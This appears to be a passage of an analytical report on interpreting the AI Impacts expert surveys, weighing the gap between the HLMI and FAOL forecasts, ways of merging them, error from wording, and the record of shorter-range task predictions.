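Nobody can check the accuracy of the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL yet, because neither milestone has arrived. People who use the AI Impacts surveys therefore have to decide how much a 69-year gap should reduce their trust in the surveys, and they have reached very different conclusions. They disagree partly about what the surveys are for. The surveys can supply a date, a range of dates, a trend in opinion or a record of what researchers believe, and the gap weakens the case for some of these uses more than others.

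### One date from two questions

Adamczewski would merge the two sets of answers. He pooled them, resampled the smaller occupations group so that both questions counted equally, and took the median probability for each year. His merged forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that most readers will remember a single number whatever the survey team publishes, and that two dates let them choose the one that suits what they already think.

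To see which date people were choosing, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only HLMI and one gave both HLMI and FAOL. News coverage has also favored the HLMI date. VentureBeat put the forecast for tasks in its headline and the 2116 date further down, and PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, gives only the earlier date.

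In these seven articles, the writers more likely took HLMI to be the main result than chose the date they preferred. HLMI comes first in the abstract, had over twice as many respondents and sounds like AGI. If the writers had chosen by preference, a skeptic or two should have cited 2116 alone, though seven articles are a small sample.

Reporting both dates doesn't prevent confusion either. Sarma and colleagues give both and treat the gap as a framing effect, but they describe HLMI there as the ability to do "most human professions", which is Müller and Bostrom's definition. Under that definition, FAOL would be the stronger milestone, so a later date for it would be coherent.

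Whether merging the answers makes sense depends on what respondents meant. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, respondents dated it twice, and averaging is sensible unless there is a reason to trust one date more. If respondents took "task" to mean something narrower than a job, they dated two events, and the merged forecast describes neither. The average of the two curves would then give the probability that one of the two events, chosen by coin toss, has happened by a given year. That could still help someone who can't tell which question better describes the event they care about, but it would mislead a pension fund that wants to know when machines could do every job.

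Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. He points out that the survey team already merges answers given in years with answers given in probabilities, which also differ widely. But those two formats concern the same milestone, and it is unclear whether the questions about tasks and occupations do.

Jakub Growiec would keep the date for tasks (HLMI) and distrust the date for occupations (FAOL), which he thinks reflects researchers' reluctance to imagine AI taking over. The FAOL date has moved much more from round to round, but that doesn't show it is too late, and doubts about it don't make the HLMI date more reliable. Growiec's explanation also doesn't cover surgery, which researchers dated after HLMI although few people would see an automated surgeon as a takeover. Someone who discards the FAOL answers for being too late would have to discard the surgery answers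 as well.

### Why more respondents would not help

The chart of the 2023 results has a narrower error band around the HLMI forecast than the 2022 chart had. Grace and colleagues warn that this is because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree. If s is the typical spread of individual answers and n the number of respondents, then

average answer to a question = m ± s/√n, roughly

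where m is the average the survey would get if every researcher answered that question. Going from 461 answers to 1,714 cuts the error term almost in half. But m depends on the question, and a larger sample only measures it more precisely.

The 22-point gap between the average chances for 20 years ahead has a standard error of at most about 3 points, so sample size matters little here. With a hundred times as many respondents, which is more people than publish at the six venues, the standard error would fall to at most about 0.3 points, but the gap would still be about 22. The larger sample would only make it more certain that the two questions get different answers.

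The survey used only two wordings to ask about human work as a whole. If they are a random sample of the many reasonable ways to ask when machines will be able to do everything people do for a living, the standard error of their average is half the gap between their results, or 11 points, compared with at most 1.5 points from the sampling of respondents. Two wordings are too few to estimate the error from wording well, but only more wordings could reduce it.

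Grace and colleagues accept that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, then even the aggregate answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. They mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it knows of only one observation of that effect. The gap between tasks and occupations is much smaller, but it has appeared in all three published rounds.

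### A range of dates

Adamczewski would rather people didn't quote a single year. In his summary, experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, when his merged forecast reaches 20% and 80% probability.

The late end of this range depends heavily on his decision to take the median of the individual curves instead of their average:

| Forecast | Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
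|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged range is narrower than either group's range and reaches 80% before both, even though merging two groups that disagree should produce a wide range. This happens because the merged forecast uses the median. Averaging the HLMI and FAOL curves instead gives a combined chance of only about 65% in 2110, halfway between 80% and 50%. The 50% date would still fall around the 2070s, so the middle of his forecast is more robust than its upper end.

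The range also doesn't show how much the respondents' answers vary. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the questions, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

Alexander's range is earlier. In June 2023 he concluded that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive in 10 to 40 years, or between about 2033 and 2063. He drew on the AI Impacts surveys, Metaculus and a model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI with as much computing power as a human brain. He allows that the question about occupations is arguably an exception. Its median in the 2023 round is 53 years after his range ends. The survey supports his range only if one sets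 aside the FAOL group, which gave nearly a third of the answers.

Jeffrey Heninger, by contrast, is comfortable rounding 2116 to "maybe never", because the fixed-years questions went no further than 50 years ahead and he doubts that anyone can forecast technology a century out. The gap therefore leaves him unsure whether the typical researcher expects AGI in the foreseeable future or thinks it might never be built.

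The raw FAOL answers support his reading for only one of the two question formats. The typical respondent who filled in probabilities gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, which is compatible with thinking it may never happen. But the typical respondent who filled in years expected a 90% chance within 100 years, which implies little doubt that FAOL will come, even if it is distant.

### How the surveys' shorter forecasts have fared

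Although HLMI and FAOL can't be scored, many of the individual tasks can. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) graded the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them. The researchers' median answers implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. The score would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 therefore judged the overall pace of the next six years well.

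The researchers were much worse at judging which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly reassigned their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests some skill, although he did this only once. But a person who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed to know the overall share in advance, and Levermore's rounding down of probabilities counts slightly against the researchers. Even so, most of their success came from predicting the total number of tasks achieved, not which ones.

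Alexander graded the same forecasts almost identically, adding only the high-school history essay to the list of achieved tasks. He was impressed by the 2016 round until he graded the 2022 one. By June 2023 he counted nine tasks as achieved, all before the researchers' median dates.

That was partly inevitable, because every 2022 median was 2024 or later, so anything AI had achieved by mid-2023 had to count as early. His more damaging finding is that eight of the nine came before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance. Well-calibrated forecasters should see that happen with about three tasks out of 32. Besides poker, two more of the nine had been achieved before the survey went out: sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple sorting programs. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, achieved five others that researchers had expected to take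 between four and ten years. Because a single product caused those five misses, they are closer to one big mistake than to five separate ones.

For the 2022 round, Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order of achievements at 0.1 to 0.2, and cites this as evidence that the forecasts contain more than zero information. This evidence is very weak, because random guesses about 32 tasks would typically produce a correlation of about 0.18, positive or negative. The task that researchers expected AI to achieve first, beating the best players of Angry Birds, was still unachieved when he wrote.

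His other reasons for keeping the forecasts don't depend on this correlation. On 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus users had beaten a simple formula based on past frequencies, although by less than on questions in general. He also argues that "better than nothing" is an easy standard to meet, since almost anyone would say that human-level AI is likelier to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia. And he fears that people who hear only "we don't know" will feel free to assume whichever date they like. The first reason is about other forecasters, and the last two support giving some range but don't show that this survey's range is right.

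Since then, the forecasts for mathematics have come to look the least accurate. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a notoriously difficult contest for university students, in 35 years (2051), and to produce theorems worthy of top journals in 50 years (2066). In the 2022 round, those dates were 2027 and 2037. AI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which Genewein and colleagues reported in 2026, was research mathematics, well beyond Putnam problems. The theorem task requires a machine to succeed routinely with theorems of its own, so one such proof doesn't complete it, but 2066 now looks much too late.

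Progress on physical tasks was slower than forecast, at least at first. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as people within five and a half years, but Levermore found that it couldn't. He judged that, up to 2023, AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

These errors bear unevenly on forecasts of HLMI, which arrives only when machines can do every task. In 2023, researchers expected the two hardest mathematical tasks to take AI the longest of the 39. AI's faster progress in mathematics therefore weakens one of their apparent reasons for putting HLMI as late as 2047, but it is little evidence of how soon machines will be able to wire a house.

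Even a good short-range record might not help in choosing a long-range date. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted AI progress during 2025. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for two benchmarks, one in machine-learning research and one in mathematics, but 20 points too low for one in cybersecurity. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the record on laundry and poker is also unlikely to show whether 2047 or 2116 is the better date.

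### The direction of change

Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. AI Impacts summarized this as a drop of one to five decades. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Among people who answered in years, Grace and colleagues found that if opinion hadn't changed, a shift in the FAOL date as large as the one they observed would occur in only about one in 200 surveys. Of the 32 individual tasks that both rounds covered, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones.

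A badly worded question can still show a trend, because the wording is the same in both years. If asking about occupations makes people multiply their estimate by four, it does so in both 2022 and 2023, and the proportional change is unaffected. The expected waits for HLMI and FAOL did shrink by about the same proportion. The wording does affect the change in years, because a third of a long wait is more years than a third of a short one.

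Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review for RAND. They rate the shift toward earlier dates as a highly robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. They add that these ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. They find the same shift in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Individual forecasters sometimes move the other way. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

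"Highly robust" seems too strong a description of the surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later, so the two questions have agreed on the direction in only one of two intervals. The small FAOL group in 2016 may explain this disagreement. The different methods are also less independent than they seem. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and everyone who forecasts AI saw them. The RAND review warns that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to shared mistakes.

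The 10% dates appear to contradict the trend, since both were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. HLMI's went from 2025 to 2027 and FAOL's from 2036 to 2037. But these dates should drift later when nothing happens. Suppose that someone in 2016 gave HLMI an 8% chance by 2023 and 10% by 2025. If it hasn't arrived by 2023 and nothing else has changed their mind, the chance that it arrives by 2025 is

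(10% − 8%) / (100% − 8%) ≈ 2%

so their new 10% date must be later than 2025. A delay of only a year or two over seven years is therefore compatible with growing optimism.

Extending the trend into the future would be a mistake, because two more annual drops of 13 years would have put the median for HLMI in 2021. Researchers who expected to give an earlier date next time would also have had reason to give an earlier date now. The shift is good evidence that a remarkable year of progress surprised them.

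### A record of what researchers believe

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, is more cautious about them than many people who cite them. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she lists experts' inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's serious limitations. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that need more dedicated analysis.

She defends them on two grounds. One is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to hurry a technology or regulate it already relies on some guess about the future, and where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a fair reply to people who would ignore the surveys and rely on their own hunches, but it doesn't show that researchers guess well. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about when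 AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed.

Her other reason is that the surveys correct mistaken beliefs about the field, such as the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. This holds up better, because a record of opinion can be accurate even if the opinions are wrong. But a statement about what researchers believe shouldn't depend on which question they happened to get, as "Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" does.

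A more modest claim holds for both questions and both answer formats: the typical respondent gave at least a 10% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2073. In the FAOL group, the typical person who answered in years put the 10% point 40 years away, and the typical person who answered in probabilities gave 10% for 50 years ahead. The HLMI group gave much higher chances in both formats. These answers are enough to refute the claim that the field regards the idea as fantasy.

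The survey is also good evidence that researchers disagree, and they may underestimate how much. Only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. But among respondents who answered in years, the middle 70% of estimates for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

For planners, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way defense ministries use scenarios. A ministry prepares for an invasion it considers unlikely if the consequences would be severe, without waiting for experts to agree on the probability. The gap between tasks and occupations matters less for this purpose because planners are interested in the early part of the forecast. The aggregate forecasts reach 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. However, the 2037 date comes from a minority who gave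 high probabilities, since at least half of those asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years answered 0%. A government may still have good reason to prepare for 2037, but the typical respondent in that group had ruled out FAOL until at least 2033.
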